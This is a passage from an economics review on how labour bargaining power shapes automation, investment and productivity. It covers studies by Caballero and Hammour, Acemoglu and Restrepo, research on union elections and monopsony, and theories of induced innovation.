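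Labour's share of business income rose from about 67% before 1974 to a peak of about 72%, then fell to about 62% during the 1980s. Meanwhile, unemployment climbed from below 3% in the 1960s to above 10%. Capital rose from about 2.5 to 2.8 times annual output, while the ratio of capital to output stayed flat in the United States.

Caballero and Hammour explain the reversal by the difference between old and new plants. An existing factory needs a fixed number of workers, so its owner has to accept higher wages and lower profits. A firm building a new plant can choose a design that uses fewer people, and it will build only if the plant earns as much as the capital would earn elsewhere. Hiring therefore falls and unemployment rises until workers' outside options are poor enough to restore profits. On this account, the labour share could fall in the 1980s even though workers kept most of the legal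 protections they had won.

The importance of new designs appears when Caballero and Hammour compare two versions of their model, one of which holds technology fixed:

| Long-run outcome | Before labour's gains | After, with fixed technology | After, with new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 69.2% | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| Unemployment | 2.7% | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Capital relative to annual output | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.85 |
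| Pay per worker (index) | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.689 |

Stronger bargaining reduces employment in both versions, but it lowers the labour share only when firms can change how they produce. That result requires firms to substitute capital for labour very easily in the long run. Caballero and Hammour estimated an elasticity of substitution between zero and 0.75 from data on all French capital. When they tried to isolate new plants, using a method they call very crude, the estimates rose to between 2.4 and 6.5, and they chose 6 for the model. *Falling labor share and rising unemployment* also estimates long-run elasticities well above one for France and Germany. The high estimates conflict with the 0.6 that Jacobo took from surveys of the literature, though part of the difference could come from how long firms have to adjust in each study.

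The model's match with French history is weaker evidence than it appears, because Caballero and Hammour chose some of the model's settings to produce unemployment of around 12%. The model also predicts that investment rises relative to output, which they acknowledge did not happen in France. But unlike a simple recession, their explanation accounts for why capital kept rising relative to output in the 1980s, even though high interest rates should have discouraged firms from using more capital.

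Caballero and Hammour's finding that capital per worker rose also seems to contradict Presidente's finding that investment falls. Both can be true, because a firm that builds fewer plants but employs far fewer people in each can invest less and still have more capital per worker. This explains only part of the difference, since Presidente measured investment per worker. The rest may be because he compared industries within a country, whereas Caballero and Hammour followed a whole economy over time.

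### When labour becomes weaker

If the French sequence ran in reverse, the labour share would fall at first, because wages would drop and profits would rise while firms kept their existing factories. Higher profits would attract investment in plants that employ more people. Unemployment would then fall, workers' outside option would improve and the labour share would recover. In Caballero and Hammour's model, the labour share would eventually rise from 64% to 69% if labour lost everything it had gained.

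France doesn't provide a test, because governments after 1986 left most of its labour law in place. The American record doesn't fit a temporary fall well, because the labour share fell fastest about half a century after unions began to shrink and has not recovered. Factories in the model last 16 to 21 years, so a delay of a decade or two would be normal, but the American delay is too long unless each new loss of bargaining power postpones the recovery again. Britain doesn't fit the reversed sequence well either. It reformed its labour market extensively in the 1980s, but Caballero and Hammour note that its labour share did not then show the large decline seen in France, Germany and Italy.

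The process might not reverse when wages fall. Firms that learned to produce with fewer workers will still know how, and machines may have become cheaper in the meantime. The recovery also depends on competition from new firms, since established firms might otherwise keep the higher profits.

In a comment that shares the French study's title, *Jobless growth*, Hall (1998) asks why unions would seek protections that eventually raise unemployment. One answer is that workers who already have jobs gain immediately, while later workers are harmed. Weakening those protections would hurt current employees first, and any benefit would go largely to people hired years later.

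### Union elections in American workplaces

Countries differ in many ways besides their unions, so the effect of unions is easier to isolate by comparing American workplaces, where employees usually vote on whether to unionise. A workplace where 51% voted in favour should resemble one where 49% did, except that only the first has a union. *Do unions affect innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian) uses such close votes to study patents. Three years after the vote, firms where the union narrowly won produced 8.7% fewer patents than firms where it narrowly lost, and their patents received 12.5% fewer citations, a rough measure of quality.

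Research is a good place to look for hold-up because a firm can seldom resell a half-finished project. Bradley and colleagues found that firms cut research spending after a union victory. They found no significant effect on patents in states with right-to-work laws, which ban compulsory union membership and fees and so weaken unions. Both results fit hold-up, but inventors also became less productive and some of the best ones left, perhaps because unions narrow pay differences. Firms also moved research to states where they had not lost a union vote, so the national loss of patents is probably smaller than the loss at the unionised sites. The study doesn't separate labour-saving patents from others, so it supports the prediction of lower investment but doesn't test the prediction about robots.

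*Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure* (Wang and Young, 2024) followed about 27,000 workplaces that held union elections between 1981 and 2005. It included votes well away from 50%, partly because unions or employers can influence which side wins a close vote. That possibility also weakens the patent study, which treats close results as almost random. Wang and Young instead compared how workplaces changed after the vote, and checked that those where the union won and those where it lost had been growing at similar rates beforehand.

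A union victory lowered the chance that a workplace would survive five years by 4 percentage points, from 82%. In manufacturing, it lowered the chance of surviving ten years by 8 points. That effect was 12 points at factories whose owners had other sites and only 3 at those whose owners had none, which suggests that firms moved production elsewhere. Employment at the owners' other factories in the same industry rose after a union victory, although the difference was no longer significant after five years. Boeing moved production of its 787 aircraft from a unionised plant in Washington State to a non-union one in South Carolina. According to Bradley and colleagues, its chief executive said that the company couldn't afford strikes every three to four years.

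Besides buying robots or investing less, a firm can avoid hold-up by relocating. Weaker unions could therefore draw production back to a workplace without changing how much the whole economy invests or automates.

DiNardo and Lee's earlier paper, *The Impact of Unionization on Establishment Closure*, compared close union votes at a similar number of workplaces but found little or no effect on survival. Wang and Young suggest that better data on which workplaces closed may explain the difference.

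Hold-up may not explain the closures. Hold-up requires workers to take money from the firm, but previous studies of these elections found little evidence that union victories raised wages much. Wang and Young also found that the effect on closures was no larger at less productive factories, which should close first if unions raised costs. The effect was larger where the employer had no other unionised sites and where the vote had been long delayed, often a sign that the employer had fought it. Some owners may close a factory because they dislike dealing with a union. Others may do so because they expect costly demands later, so hold-up could matter even if wages never rose.

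### Bargaining over jobs and investment

Strong unions distort the choice of technology partly because firms and workers usually bargain only over pay. Take the worker from the first example, who earns 25 dollars an hour, could get 15 elsewhere and does a job that a machine could do for 22. A firm that decides alone buys the machine and saves 3 dollars an hour, while the worker loses 10. If the two sides bargained over the job as well as the wage, which economists call efficient bargaining, they could agree on any wage between 15 and 22 dollars, and both would be better off than with the machine. They would choose the machine only if it cost less than 15 dollars an hour. Bargaining power would then determine the wage but not whether the firm automates, so weakening the union would not save any jobs from machines.

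However, an agreement on pay and jobs doesn't remove hold-up if the firm has already invested. In their research review *Unions and investment in intangible capital*, Cardullo and Sulis (2023) explain that to prevent hold-up, the union must also agree to the investment in a long-term contract. In the earlier example, the two sides would then subtract the full capital cost of 40 from revenue and divide the remaining 60, even if the firm could never resell the equipment. The firm would buy any further machine that brought in more than it cost, because its workers would share the cost as well as the gain.

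Such contracts are hard to keep. Once the factory exists, workers have a reason to reopen the bargain, and Hall notes that many economists therefore doubt that either side can commit in advance. Roberts adds that equipment often lasts longer than a wage contract. Workers could pay for their part of the investment at the start, but few have the money.

Repeated dealings can partly replace a contract, since a union that takes too much now will see less investment later. Workers close to retirement have less reason to care about future investment. Works councils, through which employees take part in management decisions, may also help the two sides trust each other. Another solution is to set wages for a whole industry. A firm that invests more than its competitors then doesn't have to pay higher wages, so it keeps more of the return.

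Studies of British firms reviewed by Cardullo and Sulis suggest that the effect of unions on research spending depends on what they bargain over. Where unions negotiated only wages, greater union strength was associated with less research spending. Where they also negotiated over hiring and other employment issues, research spending first rose with union strength and fell only when unions became very strong. American studies generally find that unions reduce research, while European ones find no significant effect. Weakening unions may therefore encourage investment more in the United States than in Europe, where firms and unions seem to have found other ways to limit hold-up.

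## Why automation falls first on jobs that pay above the market

Hold-up explains why a firm might avoid equipment whose returns its workers could claim. But workers' bargaining power also gives the firm a reason to automate, because they already earn more than similar people elsewhere. If two jobs are equally easy to automate, the firm saves more by automating the better-paid one. When the extra pay is a worker rent, a machine can save the firm money while making the economy as a whole poorer.

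*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) added worker rents to the task model and estimated how much these rents mattered in the United States between 1980 and 2016. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* printed the paper in May 2026 (Dizikes, 2026, *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*).

### Machines that save money but reduce output

In this model, the wage for a task is

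wage = base wage × m

The base wage is what similar workers earn in jobs that pay no rent. The wedge, m, is at least one and differs between tasks. Union contracts, licensing rules and pay norms can raise the wedge. An employer may also pay more than the base wage because it can't easily check the work and wants its workers to fear losing their jobs.

If the base wage is 20 dollars an hour and a job has a wedge of 1.35, the job pays 27. A machine that does the same work costs 24, so the firm buys it and saves 3 dollars. The worker moves to a job that pays the base wage and loses 7, leaving the two together 4 dollars worse off. Total output falls by the same amount, because the economy uses 24 dollars of resources on a machine to free a worker who produces only 20 dollars' worth elsewhere. As Acemoglu told Dizikes, it is possible to reduce costs while reducing productivity.

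Automation is inefficient in this sense whenever

wage in the task > cost of the machine > value of the worker's output elsewhere

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the last term by the average wage in the jobs that similar workers still do. If a few of those jobs also pay rents, the average might be 21 dollars instead of 20, and the loss would be 3 dollars instead of 4. A machine that cost less than 20 dollars would raise output, although the worker would still lose 7 dollars.

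A lower wedge can prevent the loss of output, but only if it brings the wage below the cost of the machine:

| Wedge | Wage | Firm's choice | Firm's cost | Worker's pay afterwards | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 27 | Machine | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 25 | Machine | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| 1.10 | 22 | Worker | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 20 | Worker | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At a wedge of 1.1 the job survives, but the worker has lost 5 of the 7 dollars of rent. The smallest pay cut that would save the job is one to just under 24 dollars, since a cut to 25 wouldn't be enough. Under efficient bargaining, the worker and the employer would agree on such a wage, and Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that their argument doesn't apply then. They assume that something, such as a national contract, keeps the wedge from adjusting fully.

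The wedge can come from bargaining power. In one version of the model, the firm uses some labour to set up a job before it hires anyone. If κ is the share of the job's labour that goes into this preparation, the wedge is

m = (1 − κ)(1 − β) ÷ (1 − κ − β)

When κ is 0.2, the wedge is 1.33 if β is 0.5 and 1.09 if β is 0.25. Halving workers' bargaining power therefore has nearly the same effect as the cut from 1.35 to 1.1. If κ is zero, the wedge is one for any β, because firms keep creating jobs until there is no surplus left to bargain over. As with hold-up, bargaining power matters here only because the firm has already spent something it can't get back.

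### Who lost the well-paid jobs

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They couldn't directly observe what share of each group's tasks firms had automated, so they estimated how far robots, specialised machinery and software had reduced the labour share in 49 industries, and attributed the loss to the groups that did routine work there. They estimated that people with postgraduate degrees had lost few tasks, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage distribution had lost 15% to 20% of theirs.

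The model predicts larger losses for the better-paid members of each group than for the lowest-paid. The lowest-paid earn no rent, so automation lowers their pay only by reducing demand for the group's work. Better-paid members can lose their rents as well. Losses should be smaller again at the very top if machines can't yet do some of the best-paid jobs.

The wage data show this U shape. For every 10 percentage points of tasks that a group lost, pay in the lower part of its wage distribution fell by about 16% relative to less affected groups. Pay fell by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles, and by about as much at the 99th percentile as at the bottom. The U shape remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for the minimum wage and for falling union membership in each group's industries, which might have produced a similar pattern by reducing the pay of better-paid manual workers.

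They also looked for rents more directly, using three kinds of evidence: pay differences between similar workers, pay losses after layoffs, and how often people quit. If automation removes jobs with rents, the affected groups should have moved into jobs that pay less, that people lose less by leaving and that they quit more often. All three happened. The implied premium in the automated jobs was:

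| Evidence | Premium |
|---|---|
| Extra pay losses in the upper part of each group | 37% |
| Pay compared with similar workers in other industries and occupations | 39% |
| Pay that laid-off workers lost when they found a new job | 20% |
| How rarely people quit for another job | 28% |
| How rarely people quit into unemployment | 45% |

The central estimate is 35%, with a standard error of 12 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 12% to 58%. The estimate from pay losses within groups also depends on where rents are assumed to begin. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat pay at a group's 30th percentile as its base wage. When they used the 20th percentile and their fullest set of controls, the premium fell to 19%, and to 7% after adjusting for job quality. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the controls include each group's share of manufacturing jobs.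 This may hide part of the effect, because many of the well-paid jobs that firms automated were in manufacturing.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between the groups, of which 10 percentage points come from lost rents. Lost rents matter most for explaining why some workers' real wages fell, rather than just growing more slowly than others'. Real wages of men without a college degree fell by 6.5% over the period. In the model, automation lowers these wages by 8% when lost rents are included, but by only 2.4% when they are left out.

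### How much productivity did lost rents cost?

According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, cost savings from automation raised total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by 3% between 1980 and 2016. Moving workers out of jobs that paid above the market cancelled 2.7 percentage points of that gain, or 90%. If the premium had been 20% instead of 35%, the loss would have been about 60% of the gain, so the paper's main estimate is a range of 60% to 90%.

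The example helps explain why the loss is so large. The machine raises output only if it costs less than the base wage of 20 dollars, which means saving at least 26% of the 27-dollar wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation saves 30% on average, only slightly more than this minimum. Dividing 26 by 30 gives a loss of about 87% of the gain, close to the 90% from the full model.

The same shortcut shows that the result is sensitive to the size of the premium. At a premium of 50%, a machine must save more than 33% to add to output, so automation with an average saving of 30% would lower productivity. Productivity also falls in the full model, by about half a per cent. A 50% premium is plausible, so the headline figures understate the uncertainty.

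The assumed saving matters just as much, because a larger saving increases the economy's gain from replacing workers without changing how much those workers lose. The 30% figure comes from industrial robots in factories, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to all machines and software because they lack data on the rest. If the average saving was really 50%, lost rents would have cancelled only about half of the gain. The AI agents that cost less than a tenth of what people charged for the same tasks would save more than 90%. If the agents' work was equally good, lost rents would cancel less than 30% of the gain, even at a premium of 35%.

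### Are the premiums really rents?

The argument about efficiency fails if the extra pay compensates for unpleasant or dangerous work. A worker who leaves a dangerous 27-dollar job for a safe one at 20 may be no worse off, and the machine then saves 3 dollars without hurting anyone. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey of working conditions to remove this part of pay. The premium fell from 37% to 28% in the estimate from pay losses within groups, and by only one or two percentage points in the estimates from pay differences and layoffs. The survey measured conditions only by industry, so the adjustment doesn't account for differences between dangerous and comfortable jobs in the same factory.

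Quit rates are better evidence against the objection that high pay only makes up for bad conditions. If that were so, these jobs would be no more attractive than others, and people would quit them just as readily. But automation moved workers out of jobs that people seldom quit.

Some of the premium may also be a reward for skill. Comparing pay between industries doesn't show whether better-paying industries hire abler people. Studying layoffs is a better test because it compares the same person's pay before and after. This method gives 20% instead of 39%, which suggests that skill could explain part of the larger figure. But some of the 20% could still reflect skills that were useful only in the old job. If the extra 7 dollars partly repaid years of training, then automation also means future workers don't need that training, and the economy loses less than the model implies.

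The model also holds wedges fixed while firms automate. Workers who fear replacement might instead accept less pay, losing rents but keeping their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that movement out of high-rent jobs accounts for about as much lost pay as the wage data show, which leaves little for pay cuts to explain. But the match is only rough, since the estimates from job moves range from 19% to about 45%. Pay cuts could have contributed a good deal, especially since Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers find that American workers' rents declined over these decades.

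### What a fall in bargaining power would do

Acemoglu and Restrepo study how automation affects workers who earn rents, meaning pay above the market wage. They do not examine how losing those rents affects automation, but their model implies that smaller rents give firms less reason to automate and stop the least efficient automation first. Whether workers benefit depends on how many of them machines could replace.

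Suppose that 100 workers earn 27 dollars an hour, and a 24-dollar machine exists for the work of 10 of them:

| | Wedge of 1.35 | Wedge of 1.10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Firms' hourly costs | 2,670 | 2,200 | −470 |
| Hourly pay of the 100 workers, including those who move | 2,630 | 2,200 | −430 |

The smaller wedge prevents all the automation and raises output by 40 dollars an hour. The 10 threatened workers earn 2 dollars more than they would have after losing their jobs, but the other 90 earn 5 dollars less. Weaker bargaining power makes the economy more efficient here, but the gain in output is much smaller than the pay workers lose.

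In the model, firms make no profit and machines sell for what they cost to produce, so the 470 dollars in savings goes to customers through lower prices. All income left after the cost of machines goes to workers as a group. The labour share of net income is therefore always 100%, so the model can't show whether weaker bargaining power would shift income from workers to owners.

The model also suggests that cheaper labour would bring back few jobs that machines already do. Acemoglu and Restrepo choose values equivalent to a σ of 0.5 and a ρ of only 0.1 in the task model's terms, so a general pay cut reassigns few tasks. Pay may matter more when a new machine arrives and firms decide which jobs to use it for. Consistent with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that industries with higher rents automated more. But those industries may also have had work that was easier to automate, and the comparison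 doesn't show what happens when the same workers lose bargaining power.

### When employers set the wage

In the cases discussed so far, a lower wage makes workers cheaper to employ. This is not always true for an employer with monopsony power, which faces so little competition for workers that it can set pay itself. To attract one more person, such an employer has to offer a higher wage, and it usually has to pay its existing staff more too.

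Suppose a firm employs 10 people at 20 dollars an hour and needs to offer 20.50 to attract an eleventh. The new worker costs 20.50 plus a raise of 0.50 for each of the other 10, or 25.50 an hour. A machine that does the same work for 24 dollars an hour is cheaper, even though the new worker would earn only 20.50. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony therefore encourages excessive automation, much as rents do. In this case, though, the workers get no rent.

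Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023), in *Monopsony and Automation*, put this into the task model. The firm compares the machine with

w(1 + 1/θ)

where θ is the percentage increase in the number of willing workers when the firm raises pay by 1%. In the example, a raise of 2.5% attracts 10% more workers, so θ is 4 and the formula gives 25 dollars. (The figure of 25.50 is slightly higher because it counts a whole extra worker.) In a fully competitive market, θ is infinite and the cost is just the wage. More employer power therefore increases automation until technology sets the limit, after which it has no further effect.

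A minimum wage can reverse the firm's decision. If the law requires 21 dollars for everyone, hiring the eleventh worker no longer raises anybody else's pay. That worker costs 21 dollars, which is less than the machine, so the firm hires the worker. A union rate of 21 dollars would have the same effect. If the firm no longer had to pay 21 dollars, it would cut wages back to 20 dollars and buy the machine. Weaker minimum wage laws or unions can therefore lower pay and increase automation at the same time.

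The American evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Azar and colleagues studied 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2015 and measured how far a few employers dominated each one. Exposure to robots reduced employment about 60% more in a highly concentrated market (at the 75th percentile) than in a less concentrated one (at the 25th). The effect on hourly wages, which they measured only up to 2007, was 35% stronger. However, they had no data on how many robots firms in each area bought, so they inferred exposure from the local mix of industries and robot use in Europe. Firms in concentrated markets may have bought more robots, or displaced workers there may have had fewer other potential employers.

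Theorists disagree about whether employer power increases automation. In *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*, Balmaceda (2025) argues that firms automate fewer jobs as their power over workers rises, and that they automate low-rent jobs rather than high-rent ones.

Research on a single industry has produced conflicting answers. Rubens (2022), in *Labor-Market Power, Deadweight Loss, and Technology Adoption*, studied Illinois coal mines between 1884 and 1902, when mines were starting to use cutting machines and miners in isolated towns had few other employers. The machines favoured unskilled labour, and an earlier version, *Oligopsony Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, found that mines' power over skilled miners reduced their use. Another early version estimated that the return on adopting the machines would have been 28% higher with ten employers in each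 local labour market than with one. Presumably, a mine that can hold down skilled miners' pay saves less by needing fewer of them.

The July 2025 revision reaches the opposite conclusion. In the new model, each mine pays for its machines first and then bargains over wages with a union of skilled miners. The union can then claim part of the return on the machines, which discourages investment. Rubens calculates that 5% more bargaining power for employers would have increased the use of cutting machines by 45%. Strikes in 1898 provide some support. Where miners went on strike, their bargaining power rose, and the mines adopted fewer machines but produced more coal.

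In this calculation, coal output would have fallen by 14% despite the extra machines, because stronger employers hold down pay by hiring fewer people, and the output lost this way outweighs the gain from mechanisation. Mine owners' gains would have risen by 62%, while workers' gains from their jobs would have fallen by 22%.

The coal result seems to conflict with Presidente's finding that strong labour institutions are associated with more robots. The type of machine may explain the difference, because mines with cutting machines still needed skilled miners, whereas the robots in Presidente's model work without the people they replace.

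## How labour's strength steers invention and productivity growth

The firms described so far choose among machines that already exist. A mine owner can replace skilled miners only if somebody has invented a machine that works without them. Inventors also respond to wages, so a change in bargaining power could affect automation for decades by changing which machines later firms can buy.

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", and that inventors will try to save whichever input has become more expensive. Historians have since used this idea to explain industrialisation, and *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) recounts two examples. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that scarce labour led American manufacturers to mechanise faster than British ones in the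 nineteenth century. Robert Allen argued that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India because British wages were higher.

High wages give a firm a reason to use fewer workers with the technology it has. But a dollar saved on machines is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages, so high wages don't obviously give the firm a reason to look for new ways of saving labour rather than capital.

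### Kennedy's frontier

Charles Kennedy answered this objection in 1964. Let a be the annual rate at which inventions reduce the labour a firm needs, and c the rate at which they reduce the capital it needs. If labour's share of costs is s, the cost of a unit of output falls each year by

sa + (1 − s)c

When labour makes up two thirds of costs, saving 1% of labour lowers the unit cost by 0.67%, while saving 1% of capital lowers it by only 0.33%. So firms prefer labour-saving inventions when labour's share of costs is large, whatever the wage. (Labour-saving progress is broader than automation here, since a better drill and a drilling robot both reduce the labour needed per hole.)

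Firms can't have as much of both kinds of progress as they like. Kennedy assumed a frontier, a = h(c), which gives the fastest labour-saving progress available for each rate of capital-saving progress. It slopes downward and gets steeper, because each further gain in saving capital costs more labour-saving progress than the last. The firm's best choice satisfies

−h′(c) = (1 − s)/s

The left side is the labour-saving progress the firm gives up for one more point of capital-saving progress. The right side is how many points of labour-saving progress that extra point is worth to the firm.

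In a steady state, the ratio of capital to output is constant, so c must be zero. The condition then becomes −h′(0) = (1 − s)/s, so the slope of the frontier at that point determines the labour share. A slope of −0.5 gives a labour share of two thirds. Neither bargaining power nor saving appears in the formula. Zamparelli (2024) explains in *Technical Change in Alternative Theories of Growth* that saving changes only output per unit of capital.

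Take the frontier a = 2 − 0.5c − 0.05c², in per cent a year. Firms then choose:

| Labour's share of costs | Labour-saving progress (a) | Capital-saving progress (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 64.1% | 1.69% | 0.59% |
| 66.7% | 2.00% | 0% |
| 70.0% | 2.33% | −0.71% |

In the last row, firms accept inventions that use more capital because these save so much labour. This resembles France after 1968, when the labour share was high and capital rose relative to output.

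Suppose workers lose bargaining power and their pay falls by a fifth. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, labour's share of costs drops from 66.7% to 64.1%, and firms move from the middle row to the top one. If wages then grow by 2% a year, as before, they rise 0.31 percentage points faster than inventions save labour, so labour becomes slightly more expensive per unit of output, while capital becomes 0.59% cheaper each year. Because σ is below one, labour's share of costs rises again. It recovers half of the loss in about 17 years and eventually returns to two thirds.

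The theory doesn't determine how long the recovery takes. If the last term of the frontier were 0.25c² instead of 0.05c², firms would find it harder to switch between the two kinds of progress, and making up half of the loss would take more than 80 years. Such a frontier could explain why the American labour share has not recovered since its steep fall after 2000. But the prediction of a recovery is hard to test, because the theory is consistent with both a quick recovery and almost none.

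The recovery also depends on σ. If σ were above one, cheaper labour would raise labour's share of costs. Firms would respond by saving more labour, which would lower labour cost per unit of output and raise labour's share further, so the share would never return to its old level.

The calculation assumes that workers and employers bargain only over pay and that firms then decide how many people to employ. *Bargain your share* explains that the direction of the effect depends on σ only under this assumption. If the two sides also bargain over employment, stronger workers get a larger share in the short run whatever σ is, and employment changes only later, as firms adjust their capital.

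### Nordhaus's criticism and the replies

The labour share of two thirds came from the assumed slope of −0.5. With a slope of −0.6, the share would settle at 62.5%, and Kennedy's theory doesn't explain why the slope should have one value rather than the other. William Nordhaus criticised this weakness in 1973, and mainstream interest in the theory declined afterwards. Tavani and Zamparelli (2020), in *Labor-Augmenting Technical Change and the Labor Share*, identify two main criticisms in his paper. First, the position of the frontier doesn't depend on research spending, so the theory can explain the direction of progress but not its speed. Second, the frontier keeps the same shape whatever firms have already invented. If a century of labour-saving inventions made further ones harder to find, the slope would change, and so would the labour share.

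Firms in Kennedy's model also have an odd objective. They try to cut their current costs as fast as possible, whereas economists normally assume that firms maximise profits over time. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, explains why Kennedy and his followers avoided the normal assumption. A better technology raises profits more in a larger firm, so a competitive firm that could choose both its technology and its size might want to grow without limit, and the model would then have no sensible solution.

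Since the late 1990s, Acemoglu and others have solved this problem by separating inventors from users. In their models of directed technical change, an inventor holds a monopoly over each new machine and sells it to many competing firms. Inventors earn more from machines whose products sell at high prices and from machines that many workers can use. When labour is scarce, the products it makes sell at higher prices, but fewer workers are available to use the machines. If σ is below one, the price effect is stronger, so inventors concentrate on making scarce labour more productive. This supports Kennedy's result in a model where inventors seek profit and pay for their research.

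Making labour more productive doesn't necessarily help workers. When σ is below one, firms need fewer hours of work for the same output and can't easily use the extra productivity, so pay falls relative to the return on capital. Acemoglu reports a more general result, that whenever an input becomes scarcer, new technology leaves it earning less relative to other inputs than it would have earned with the old technology. The reverse also holds, so if weaker wage floors lead firms to hire more people, making labour less scarce in production, new technology should become more favourable to labour. This could reverse part of the initial loss in pay.

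### When expensive labour discourages invention

The direction of invention is a separate matter from its speed. Acemoglu's 2010 paper asks when scarce or expensive labour leads to more advanced technology overall. An inventor chooses how advanced a technology to develop, which we can call θ, and weighs the gain to its users against the cost of research:

maximise G(L, θ) − C(θ)

Here G measures what firms can produce with L workers and technology θ, and C is the cost of developing it. A fall in L leads to a more advanced technology only if

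∂²G/∂L∂θ < 0

Scarce labour encourages the invention of machines that lower labour's marginal product, which is the output that one more worker adds, because these machines are worth most to firms with few workers. It discourages the invention of machines that make an extra worker more useful, since those are worth most where there are many workers to use them. Under certain conditions, a wage above the market level has the same effect as scarce labour because it reduces employment.

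Acemoglu gives an example in which technology shifts tasks from people to capital, with θ as the weight on capital. When a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5, θ rises from 0.75 to 0.8 and employment falls by almost half. Weaker labour institutions would reverse this:

| | Wage of 5 | Wage of 4, same technology | Wage of 4, after inventors respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (θ) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
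| Employment (wage of 5 = 100) | 100 | 140 | 195 |
| Total pay (wage of 5 = 100) | 100 | 112 | 156 |

Inventors' response more than doubles the gain in jobs, and workers as a group earn much more in total despite the lower wage. These gains are large because employment in the example is unusually sensitive to pay. The pay cut can also lower total output even though more people work. Inventors receive only part of the value of their technology, so they already develop too little of it, and cheaper labour reduces their effort further.

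In most standard models of economic growth, better technology raises labour's marginal product, so expensive labour would discourage technological progress and weaker bargaining power would speed it up. This is always true in a Cobb-Douglas economy, where σ is one.

When σ differs from one, the answer depends on what the technology does. If output doubles whenever labour and capital both double, a technology that makes capital more productive always raises labour's marginal product, while one that makes workers more productive lowers it only if the labour share is below 1 − σ. With Jacobo's value of 0.6 for σ, that threshold is 40%, well below any recent official figure for the US labour share. Expensive labour should therefore discourage both types of invention.

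Machines that replace people in some tasks are more likely to meet Acemoglu's condition. In his basic version of the task model, they meet it if further progress is cheap or labour's share of income is small. In his version where production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land, they always meet it. A fall in pay should then slow the invention of machines that replace workers but speed up the invention of tools that help them, so it could raise or lower overall productivity growth.

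Acemoglu shows that wages can rise over time even if each new technology lowers labour's marginal product when firms adopt it, because earlier inventions continue to add to productivity. The long rise in wages since the Industrial Revolution is therefore not enough to show that technology usually raises labour's marginal product. Acemoglu thinks the inventions of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may have lowered it, while today's do not.

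Bargaining complicates the comparison between expensive and scarce labour. In the first hold-up example, equipment raised a worker's output from 35 to 45 dollars an hour. With β at 0.25 and an outside option of 15, the bargained wage would rise from 20 to 22.50, so the firm would keep only 7.50 of the extra 10 dollars. If a minimum wage of 22.50 already applied, the investment would not raise pay and the firm would keep all 10. Acemoglu notes that a wage floor can encourage the adoption of technology when workers and firms share rents. Removing the floor would then discourage investment, even in equipment that makes workers more productive.

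### Marx and his successors

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that one could compile a whole history of inventions made since 1830 solely to arm employers against workers' revolts. He considered the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, the most important of them. On this view, a machine may be worth inventing even if it costs more than the workers it replaces, because it can't strike. That advantage disappears if workers are too weak to strike.

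Later economists in the classical-Marxian tradition expressed the link between wages and invention as a rule that firms adopt a new technique if it raises the rate of profit at the current wage. Suppose a technique saves 2% of labour but needs 3% more capital for the same output. It raises the rate of profit if 2s > 3(1 − s), where s is the labour share, so the share must be above 60%. If the share fell from 64% to 58%, firms would no longer adopt the technique. Fewer techniques that save labour but need more capital are therefore worthwhile when the labour share falls.

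This rule doesn't explain where new techniques come from. Tavani and Zamparelli fill the gap with a model in which firms divide their reinvested profits between more capital and research. More capital lets a firm expand, while research reduces the labour it needs. A higher labour share leaves less profit to spend on either, but makes saving labour more valuable. In the model, the second effect is stronger, and productivity grows at a rate proportional to

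[s/(1 − s)]^(α/(1 − α))

where α measures how strongly research spending affects productivity growth. If α is 0.5, the exponent is one. A fall in the labour share from 66.7% to 64.1% would then lower productivity growth by about a tenth, for example from 2% to 1.8% a year.

In Tavani and Zamparelli's model, however, a loss of bargaining power would lower the labour share and productivity growth only for a time, and would eventually raise employment. They represent workers' strength by how much wages rise when unemployment falls. In the long run, stronger workers end up with the same labour share but lower employment, because it takes more unemployment to restrain their pay. The long-run labour share depends instead on the proportion of profits that owners save. Higher saving means more investment and more demand for labour, which raises both the labour share and productivity growth.

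Zamparelli compares other theories outside the mainstream, which disagree about whether a higher labour share speeds up productivity growth. If productivity grows mainly because firms gain experience as they invest, a higher labour share can slow that growth by reducing the profits that pay for investment. In some post-Keynesian models, which treat demand as a limit on output even in the long run, higher wages increase consumption. Firms then sell more, spend more on research and raise productivity faster. In these models, weaker bargaining power slows growth only if the lost consumption has a larger effect than the extra profit.

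### The case that weak labour slows productivity growth

The Dutch-based economist Alfred Kleinknecht has argued for decades that making workers cheaper and easier to dismiss slows productivity growth. In *How structural reforms of labor markets contribute to a productivity crisis*, Kleinknecht (2026) blames such reforms for part of the slowdown in Europe, Japan and the United States since about 2005. His main argument about wages concerns old machines rather than new inventions. A firm keeps a machine running as long as its operator produces more than the wage, so when wages rise, the oldest machines become unprofitable and the firm replaces them with better ones.

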